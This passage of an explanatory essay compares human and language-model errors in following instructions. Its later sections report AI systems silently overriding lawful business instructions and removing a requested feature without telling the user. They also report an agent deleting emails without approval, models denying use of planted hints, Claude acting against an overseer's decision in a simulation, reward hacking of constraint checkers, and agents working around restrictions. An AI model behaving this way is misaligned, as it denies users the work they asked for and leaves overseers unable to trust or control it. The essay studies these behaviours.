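Slowing down and checking is an obvious remedy for many of these errors. Slowing down usually helps people, and the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's diffusion model (1978) describes by how much. It treats a quick choice as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. If *v* is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, *a* is the gap between the two thresholds and *s* is the amount of noise, the chance of an error is 1 / (1 + e^(*va*/*s*²)).

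When *va*/*s*² is 2, the person errs 12% of the time. Doubling the gap between the thresholds cuts the error rate to 1.8%, but the decision takes about two and a half times as long. Doubling the gap again roughly doubles the time and lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points. If the person has misread the instruction, the evidence tends to build towards the wrong answer (*v* is negative), so taking more care makes the error more likely.

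People also slow down just after an error, as Patrick Rabbitt showed in 1966, typically by tens of milliseconds in simple choice tasks. They may do this partly out of surprise, not just caution. In 2009, Wim Notebaert and colleagues made a task so hard that correct answers were rarer than errors, and people slowed down after the correct ones.

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, no matter how hard the choice is. It can do more computation on a problem only by writing more tokens, which reasoning models do before they answer.

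### Switching thinking on and off

The cleanest way to test whether thinking longer helps is to compare the same model with thinking on and off. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) did this with the 541 IFEval prompts on five Qwen3 models, then repeated the test on four models from another family, Hunyuan. The checker received only the final answer.

| Model | Joint compliance, thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts passed only with thinking | Prompts passed only without |
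|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan 7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

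The overall changes are small, but 10% to 24% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Some would probably have switched after any small change to the prompt, and the study did not include another small change for comparison.

The direction of the change depended on the type of constraint. Senthil Kumar classes five types as "planning" because they involve the whole answer: the word count, how often a letter appears, the number of highlighted sections, the number of placeholders, and a set number of paragraphs with a fixed first word in one of them. Nine types are classed as "precision" because one wrong token can break them, including avoiding commas, writing only in capitals, ending with an exact phrase and repeating the request word for word.

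| Change in pass rate with thinking on, in points | Qwen3, all five sizes | Hunyuan 1.8B | Hunyuan 4B | Hunyuan 7B | Hunyuan A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −8.5 | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Other | +0.6 | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

The Qwen3 column is partly circular, because Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results and put a constraint in the precision group if thinking consistently made compliance with it worse. The Hunyuan columns are better evidence because the groups were fixed beforehand. If the pattern holds, thinking should help a model meet the 100-word requirement in the example request but make it more likely to add a stray comma or leave out "Over to you".

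### Earlier reports of lower compliance

Two 2025 studies found that reasoning lowers compliance, sometimes substantially. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, the share of constraints met fell from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 86.9% to 79.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only one model, Mixtral, improved.

Built-in reasoning lowered scores far less in the same study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without it and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The large drops therefore came from asking models to reason when their developers hadn't trained them to, and that request was itself one more instruction to follow.

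Li and colleagues read through the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. It helped with some exact formats; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, repeated a request word for word only when it reasoned first. Senthil Kumar found the opposite for that constraint in Qwen3, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

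Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, gave 23 reasoning models 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints added. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint 50.7% of the time. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason by imitating long worked solutions, which raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 23.1% but cut the rate at which it met every constraint from 16.0% to 7.9%.

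Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left the same model at 10.5%. Adding a small reward for using the markers that separate working from answer raised this to 14.5%. Much of the decline may occur because training that rewards only correct answers does not reward the model for continuing to follow other instructions.

### Testing the proposed causes

Longer answers give a model more chances to break a rule, and thinking made the average Qwen3 answer 11 to 67 words longer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. But breaking a rule may also make an answer longer. For example, a model that keeps writing after "Over to you" both breaks the rule and lengthens the answer, and matching by length discards many such cases.

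Another suggested explanation is that reasoning draws attention away from the instruction. Li and colleagues measured how much attention a small Qwen model gave to the words of each constraint while it wrote the answer. Attention was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell most where reasoning had led the model to break a constraint. Some drop is inevitable, because a model's attention weights always add up to 1 and reasoning adds hundreds of tokens that share them. The correlation also can't show that low attention caused the failures. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) suggests that too much attention to constraints may harm the reasoning.

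Fu and colleagues blame distance: a long working separates the instruction from the answer. They tested this in several ways.

- They sorted answers by the length of the working. Compliance fell as the working got longer, but harder problems also lead to longer working.
- They added the word "Wait" whenever a small model tried to stop thinking, which kept the problems the same. Compliance still fell as the number of forced extensions rose from two to eight.
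- They capped the length of responses during training. Joint compliance was 19.0% with a cap of 1,000 tokens and 14.3% with 8,000, although it rose slightly between 2,000 and 4,000. The mathematics score rose from 28.7% to 39.8% over the full range.
- They repeated the constraint at the end of the working. Qwen3-32B's joint compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

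The last result is the most useful in practice, but repeating the instruction adds emphasis as well as bringing it closer. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance.

A model can also plan correctly and then not follow the plan. When asked for two poems totalling at least 300 words, Qwen3 1.7B planned 150 words for each but wrote only 247 altogether. Senthil Kumar used a separate program to score how relevant the model's reasoning was to each constraint. For planning constraints, that score had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the answer met the constraint.

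Senthil Kumar also tested whether the damage starts before the model writes anything, by copying activations on the prompt from the setting that passed into the one that failed. For 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one such copy fixed the answer. This is hard to interpret, because in these models a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The two settings differ only in a marker after the prompt, so the copied activations should have been almost identical to the ones they replaced. Tiny numerical differences that tipped borderline answers could explain the repairs, especially since the repair rates were nearly the same whichever part of the network the activations came from.

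### What newer models show

Newer models clearly do better on harder tests with thinking than without it. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and checked whether the final answer met them all.

| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B (off, on) | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (off, on) | 22.3% | 37.6% |
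| GPT-OSS 120B (low effort, high effort) | 12.7% | 23.1% |

Thinking raised the Qwen3.5 models' compliance by 12 to 15 points, while going from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised it by only about 7. Thinking also made responses seven to nine times as long. Compliance rose even though this put thousands of extra tokens between the constraints and the answer, which is evidence against distance as a general cause of failures. Xu and colleagues also found that models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from the last turn.

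The results may still be compatible with Senthil Kumar's. Many IFBench constraints require counting or putting a word at an exact position, and a model can work these out in advance. Qwen3.5 is also a later family than Qwen3, so better training may account for some of the difference. Nobody has run both tests on the same models with the constraints sorted the same way.

With thinking on, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the ComplexIF study, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) tested nested constraints, such as a word limit for one item in a list inside a section. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, both at high thinking effort. They met every constraint in 49.3% and 42.0% of prompts with one level of nesting, and in 35.3% and 22.7% of prompts with three. Mao and Chen credit the models' explicit reasoning about the constraints, but they never tested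 the models with it turned off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 met every constraint in only 5.3% of prompts with one level and 2.7% with three. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) also found large differences between reasoning models, with GPT-5 well ahead of the earlier o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as its presence. For constraints on computer code, *CIFE* (2025) reports consistent gains from reasoning.

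Asking a model to think longer does not always make it do so. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens of thinking whether it was asked for up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. Models also often fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language or format to use or how long it should be. In *ReasonIF* (2025), every open model tested followed such instructions in less than 25% of its reasoning traces.

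### Catching slips and mistakes

People catch slips more easily than mistakes because a slip clashes with what they intended, while a mistake goes according to plan and so doesn't look wrong. Panko's figures imply that Allwood's students caught about 85% of their execution errors and roughly 60% of other errors, excluding skipped steps, which they never noticed.

The difference can be larger at work. In 1984, David Woods analysed simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants and found that crews noticed about half of their errors of execution but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were caught only by people who came to the situation fresh. Reason's book *Human Error* (1990) pools several studies and reports a narrower gap, with people detecting about 86% of slips and lapses, 73% of rule-based mistakes and 70% of knowledge-based ones. A wrong diagnosis can be harder to notice than a wrong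 sum because it can seem to fit the facts for a long time, while a wrong sum often leads to an odd result.

Language models can check their work too, but the check can fail in the same way as the original attempt. Qwen3 4B had to write a staff assessment in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. In its reasoning, the model went through the planned headings and phrases one by one, wrongly counted no "i" in "Reliability" and "Punctuality", and reached a total of five. The answer contained 69, followed by a note giving the count as five. Senthil Kumar classes this as a failure to carry out the plan, but the plan itself contained too many, so the failure began in the reasoning.

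Li and colleagues had models review their reasoning and answer and revise them if necessary. On IFEval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, well above the 63.6% it scored when answering directly, but the smallest Llama's score fell from 40.7% to 34.9%. On ComplexBench, which combines instructions in more complicated ways, most models scored lower after reviewing their work, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.1% to 65.2%. In Vasileva's benchmark, a second pass brought only a small gain.

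The same study trained a classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. Nearly all the models did better when they reasoned only in those cases than when they always reasoned, but on IFEval most still scored slightly lower than with no reasoning.

Some checks require looking something up. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) describes agents that answered questions about data without opening the data. GPT-5.4 stopped doing this when reasoning was turned on. GPT-5.5 did it at every setting, and at low effort it answered 96% and 98% of the questions on two tests without using a tool. More reasoning changed those rates only slightly, although on one of the tests GPT-5.5 at high effort was right more than twice as often when it opened the data as when it didn't.

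### Knowing when an answer is wrong

Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones are doubtful. CogBattery tested this by asking its 54 models two-choice general-knowledge questions and having them rate their confidence. Hou and colleagues scored the ratings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

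| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.573 |

On average, the models were less accurate and more confident than people, and 47 of the 54 had a lower AUROC. Their token probabilities were much more informative than their stated ratings. In 41 models where both options were among the most likely tokens often enough to compare, the probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.763, against 0.569 for the stated ratings. Across the 48 models for which the researchers could calculate it, the AUROC from token probabilities was 0.705, about the same as for people. The stated ratings apparently leave out much of the information in the token probabilities.

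CogBattery also had models judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each judgement. A model that can tell its good judgements from its bad ones should vary its bets, but 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount. Gemma3 27B, for example, was right 86.7% of the time and always bet low. Much of this had little to do with confidence. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for.

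All of these are open-weight models, and most are small. Among the nine largest that answered directly, the AUROC gap was 0.026 and could be due to chance. For commercial models, Hou and colleagues cite Yoshizawa and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-4 had a lower AUROC than people on four-choice questions about Japanese general knowledge but not on two-choice ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this shows little about current models. Judging whether you know a fact also differs from judging whether you followed an instruction, such as leaving out every comma.

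### Errors that lead to more errors

An unnoticed error can affect later steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests execution alone by supplying both the knowledge and the plan in the prompt. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

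Small error rates compound over a run, as they do in joint compliance. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and one error spoils the run, half of all runs will have failed by step ln 0.5 / ln *p*. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points per step allows a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without thinking, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy per step. Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers to vary how many were wrong.

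With an error-free record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse the more errors the record contained, even though its length stayed the same. Planted answers had a similar effect in the n-back task. Larger models were less affected by length alone but no less affected by their own errors.

Thinking removed this effect in Qwen3, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. They also note that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. Showing a non-thinking model only its most recent turns also helped, which supports the second explanation.

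Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of room for text because the checks were long. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without it, none of the models could add more than about six numbers at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high effort, it was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024. Its accuracy fell at 2,048, where at high effort it got 94% right in the original wording and 65% in an equivalent one.

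Sinha and colleagues contrast the models' decline with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. They didn't test people, but the general claim is well supported. Practice changes a person's memory and skills, so they can improve even after a bad start. A model's parameters stay the same during a conversation, so it can benefit from earlier turns only through their text, which includes any errors made there.

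People can also get worse during long, dull tasks. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. They probably got worse because their attention flagged, not because they were following the example of their own earlier misses.

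## Knowingly departing from an instruction

A violation needs a different remedy from a slip. Someone who types a forbidden comma out of habit has slipped but wants to comply, so a reminder or a second read-through may help. Neither will help much when someone remembers the instruction but disagrees with it, and deliberately keeps the commas in a list of names to make it readable.

In people, errors and deliberate violations also seem to be separate tendencies. In 1990, James Reason and colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they made errors, such as turning on the wipers when they meant the lights, and how often they committed violations, such as deliberately speeding late at night. Violations became less common with age, but errors did not, and men reported more violations than women. The drivers were reporting on themselves, and some may have been franker than others, but general carelessness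 would not easily explain these different patterns.

### Breaking rules at work

Safety specialists, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sort violations by circumstance. A routine violation has become the normal way of working. A situational violation happens when conditions, such as too few staff, make the rule hard to follow. An exceptional violation is a risk someone takes to solve an unusual problem.

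Nurses are supposed to scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and medication so that a computer can confirm they match, but they sometimes bypass this check. In 2008, the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues reported that nurses had overridden the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. They also found 15 kinds of workaround, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes to carts and doorjambs, and 31 causes of these workarounds, including torn labels, soaked or chewed wristbands, and failing batteries.

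The 10.3% includes some sensible exceptions and misses some real violations, so it is not a violation rate. A nurse may be right to override the alert if a label won't scan and the patient needs the drug. If a nurse instead scans a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb, the log shows no override even though the nurse has broken the rule.

### Asking a model why it did it

To call a model's error a violation, a researcher needs evidence that the instruction was in the model's input, that the model could have followed it, and that the error didn't come from habit or confusion. The model's own account of the error is poor evidence for any of this.

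SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an email agent to suggest messages to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The rule seems to have dropped out of the agent's context when the software compressed a very large inbox, and the agent started deleting messages. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the rule was no longer in its context, the agent couldn't have remembered it and could have based this confession entirely on Yue's question.

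The developer Drew Breunig warns that models nearly always apologise when a user confronts them, even about a good decision. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) suggests pretending to be angry after a model has done excellent work, to see how quickly it gives in.

Denials aren't reliable either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) planted hints in questions and checked whether models admitted using them. In 1,281 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. It acknowledged the hint in 899 of these, admitted it only under questioning in 65, and denied it in 317. Some of the denials may be true, since a model can reach the hinted answer by its own mistake.

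People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they praised its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered.

What a model writes before its answer is usually better evidence of whether it knowingly departed from an instruction than what it writes afterwards. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models summarised documents containing false or doubtful claims. Even when told to report only what the document said, GPT-4o sometimes stated the exact opposite without comment. This could be habit, because a model is more likely to produce the familiar version of a fact. In another example, the model identified the document as fabricated propaganda in its working, then departed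 from it in the summary. That looks much more like a decision, although, as with any written working, the stated reason may not have caused the answer.

Researchers could also change what the writer gains by breaking a rule against commas. A writer who keeps commas to make a list readable should drop them if each name can go on its own line. If the commas come from habit, the writer will also put one after "However", where the sentence is just as easy to read without it.

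### Silent changes to business documents

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) is the largest measurement of possible violations in ordinary office work. AlShikh tested 15 models on 145 lawful, clear work instructions from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. A model was supposed to write what the user asked for, or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. AlShikh counted a response as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so.

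Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. Gemini 4 Neon was the highest of them at 13.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%, which leaves an average of about 4.5% for the remaining 11. The gap was widest in four areas:

| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
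| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All 12 areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

Each area had about 12 prompts, so Claude's figure for each one is based on roughly two dozen answers. If the areas were similar in size, these four account for nearly two-thirds of Claude's overrides, and its override rate in the other eight was about 20%.

Opus 5.5 had 62 overrides in 145 scheduled prompts (42.8%), but its rate among completed runs was 46.3%, which implies that about 11 runs gave no usable result. The same calculation for Fable 5.2, whose rate among completed runs was 35.8%, implies about 25 such runs. If all of these runs had been overrides, the rates would have been about 50% and 47%. The missing runs could therefore account for most of the difference between the two Claude models, but they can't explain why both had much higher rates than the other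 models.

How the outputs are judged matters more. Suppose a company asks for a contract that lets it pay suppliers after 120 days. A model that writes "60 days" has plainly overridden the instruction. If a model writes "120 days, subject to applicable law", one judge might decide that it weakened the clause, and another that it added what most lawyers would. A strict judge would count more departures for every model, but the increase would be largest for Claude if Claude adds more phrases of this kind than other models do.

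AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the result. He is the chief technology officer and co-founder of Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic for the customers who would care most about the result. MIT Technology Review lists him in the same role and names the firm's Palmyra models. If someone without a stake repeated the test, using judges who didn't know which model wrote each draft, that would settle much of the doubt.

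### Whether the overrides are violations

The title of AlShikh's paper attributes a motive to the models, but a count of overrides can't establish motive. When AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of its overrides, Claude admitted to substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. Models confess readily, so the 75.4% means little without a control in which the researcher makes the same accusation about drafts that followed the instruction exactly.

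The model's silence doesn't show concealment either. A person who makes a slip doesn't report it, because they haven't noticed it. If most payment clauses in a model's training text say 30 or 60 days, the model might write "60 days" out of habit, just as it puts a heading where none belongs. We could test this by asking for terms that are just as unusual but harmless, such as paying suppliers within three days. A model with a habit of writing standard terms would change those too, while a model trying to protect the suppliers would keep them.

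A few days before AlShikh's paper appeared, Anthropic responded to similar complaints from users, who accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially machine learning research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes a company spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, who denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to do this. Arbus said that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules that it made for itself during a long task. A model doing this would be following an instruction that no user gave. The explanation is less convincing for AlShikh's prompts, which were single work orders that gave a model little time to make such rules.

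One of the complaints came from Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service, who wanted to build racial filters into the product. By his account, Claude agreed to add the policy, later removed it and didn't report the removal. If that is accurate, this case is more likely to be a violation than most of the others, because Claude's earlier agreement suggests that it had understood the request.

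People also had an earlier reason to distrust Anthropic. In June 2026, Fable 5 came with safeguards that made it less effective at some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic apologised for this. Poor work caused by the safeguards was not a violation by the model, because the developer had chosen them, but a user who saw only the output could hardly have known that.

Breunig's experience suggests a more ordinary cause for some silent changes. When he ran experiments with Claude, an offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later could lead it to change many variables on the next run without telling him. Taking such a remark as an order is a comprehension failure. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and says it also affects models with their guardrails removed, which excessive caution can't easily explain. Breunig blames training that encourages models to proceed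 without checking in, and says that written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem.

The motive is easier to see in some simulations. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which Claude reported an apparent cover-up to a company's leadership. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the cover-up anyway and coached them on whistleblowing. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. Claude's behavior resembles the well-meant violations that safety regulators describe, though rejecting its concerns isn't quite the same as ordering it to drop them.

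Fewer violations would not always be better. Anthropic tests for models that pursue their own motives against a user's instructions and for "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request. A model that never departed from an instruction would fail the harmful compliance test every time. For a lawful business document, the model could avoid both problems by openly declining the part it objects to, or by writing the draft as requested and listing its objections separately.

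### The letter and the purpose of a rule

People often excuse someone who breaks the wording of a rule but respects its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make the same allowance. They gave people and models short stories about rules and asked how far they agreed that the main character had broken the rule. In one set, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb the customers:

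| | Purpose defeated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| Wording broken | Joe brings his unruly dog | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog |
| Wording kept | Bill brings a naughty pet monkey | Steve has dinner with colleagues |

The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The original stories were online, so models might have seen them in training. The researchers therefore also wrote new versions after the four models in the first experiment had finished training. They collected answers from 115 people and from 240 separate runs of each model: Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

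Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected the judgements of people and of all four models. When a character violated the wording, people's agreement that the character had broken the rule rose by 3.08 points on the rating scale in the old stories and by 2.78 points in the new ones. The researchers hadn't expected the smaller effect in the new stories, but all four models also gave less weight to the wording there. The models had never seen the new stories, so they are unlikely to have produced the same shift by copying remembered answers.

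The models did not match human judgement in every respect. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied their answers only about half as much as people did, even though the researchers had set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to best match the spread of human answers. Later experiments brought the total to 13 models and added instructions to answer under time pressure. Some models ignored these instructions, which is reasonable because a deadline doesn't limit a model's thinking as it does a person's. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models that allowed it, although it led GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 5 to give somewhat more weight to purpose.

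GPT-4o also did badly on the attention check. It failed the check in 992 of its 3,840 answers, or 26%, which the researchers discarded, while only 3 of the 120 people they recruited failed. Westwood's survey program, by contrast, almost never failed such checks. GPT-4o's temperature may explain the difference, since the researchers had to set it to 1.8 to match the variety of human answers, which is high enough to make the model's output erratic.

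These results show that models can distinguish an instruction's wording from its purpose, but not how they would act, because judging another person's conduct is a different task from following a rule oneself. Making this distinction is useful when the user has forgotten an obvious exception, such as the guide dog, but risky when the model gets the purpose wrong. For example, a model might assume that payment terms are meant to be fair to both sides when the user had already negotiated them in the company's favour.

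### Passing the check and missing the point

Like Bill's monkey, a language model can follow the wording of an instruction and defeat its purpose. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a question, and three models acting as judges rated its explanation 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed IFBench's checking program, but the judges rated it 2.00.

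Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. All of them answered well without the constraints, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the worse answers. Some loss is unavoidable because an odd constraint can spoil a good answer, but a writer could easily meet others, for example by including five numbers in a full explanation.

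Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen answer quality fall when they trained Tülu with rewards from checking programs. Yoon and colleagues explain why this happens with Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraint and *y* the answer, then

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

The first term on the right measures how well the answer meets the constraint, and the second measures how natural the answer is as a reply to the request alone. The third is the same for every answer. A checking program rewards only the first term, so training can raise that term while lowering the second.

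Simply adding the second term to the reward caused a new problem, because models learned to repeat predictable phrases. Yoon and colleagues therefore had the untrained model answer each request once with the constraint and once without it, and measured how probable each answer was as a reply to the request alone. During training, an answer that met at least one constraint earned a small bonus if its probability fell between those two values. If it was more probable than the unconstrained answer, it earned nothing at all. The table gives averages over five small models:

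| | Constraint score on IFBench | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Reward from the checker only | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| With the added bonus | 34.6 | 4.6 |

The bonus preserved quality but more than halved the gain in compliance. Some of the lost compliance was probably worth little, since the quality of answers that newly passed the checker fell by about 2 points under the checker-only reward and 0.3 with the bonus.

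People also satisfy rules in ways that defeat their purpose. In a work-to-rule, employees protest by following every regulation exactly. According to the political scientist James C. Scott, Paris taxi drivers have brought traffic to a standstill by obeying the whole traffic code. The tactic works because everyone, including the drivers, knows that the city depends on people bending the rules a little.

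Nothing in DeepSeek's answer suggests that kind of protest. If training rewarded passing the check, a model could learn to give empty answers without aiming to frustrate the user. Pupils drilled for an exam are a closer comparison, since they may write whatever earns marks without deciding to neglect the subject. But Yoon and colleagues did not trace DeepSeek's answer to its training, so this explanation is likely but not established.

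### Agents that work around restrictions

Agents have more opportunities to break rules because they act as well as write. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. SmarterArticles describes a study from the same month by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Pressure to finish seems to be one cause, as it is for people. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), three open-weight models broke rules in 51.4% of runs when they worked alone in a set-up that encouraged persistence. The rate was 25.0% when a user asked them why they were doing things, and 35.4% when they worked alone but had to document their own actions. Models sometimes take an action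 even when they know it is out of bounds. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that six of seven models often continued with a simulated harmful action, although they said when asked directly that it would hurt real people. The models weren't simply ignorant of the harm, but they could still have neglected what they knew, as people can when they break a rule they are able to recite.

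### Why a count of complaints is not an error rate

In August 2026, news outlets reported that AI systems were ignoring their users more and more often. In *Восстание машин?* ("Rise of the machines?"), published on the website of the Russian broadcaster Channel Five, Mokryakov (2026) cited figures from The Guardian showing that reports of AI disobedience nearly doubled from June to July.

A count of this kind depends on at least three things: the number of times people use the systems (*U*), the share of uses in which a system disobeys (*f*), and the share of those failures that someone reports (*r*). The expected number of genuine reports is *U* × *f* × *r*. If use grows by 20% in a month and publicity raises the share of failures reported by 60%, the number of reports rises by 92% even though the failure rate has not changed.

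Publicity can easily increase the number of complaints. The November complaints about Claude multiplied after one widely read post, and people who might have ignored a bad result had a new word for it, "sabotage". Users also label their own reports, so a count of disobedience can include misunderstood requests, instructions that had dropped out of the context and ordinary slips. Reports can still reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. To estimate a rate, though, researchers need to know how many chances the systems had to fail, as AlShikh did with a fixed set of prompts.

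## Whether people and models fail on the same tasks in the same way

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published in January 2025, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that machine errors are unlike human ones. They say people's mistakes follow a familiar pattern. Most occur at the edge of what a person knows, and they cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit that they don't know. Institutions have built safeguards around this pattern. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same job for too long.

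By their account, a language model makes mistakes at seemingly random times, on any subject, and with full confidence. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to generate the claim that cabbages eat goats. They find these errors distinctive for how strange they are, rather than for how often they happen or how much harm they do.

Schneier and Sanders also list some resemblances. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Some of the tricks that get models to break their developers' rules also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else. Their claim is about the overall pattern of errors, and it makes at least four predictions:

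- Knowing which questions people find hard should be little help in guessing which ones a model will get wrong.
- A model's errors should not cluster, either by subject or on particular questions.
- A model should be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.
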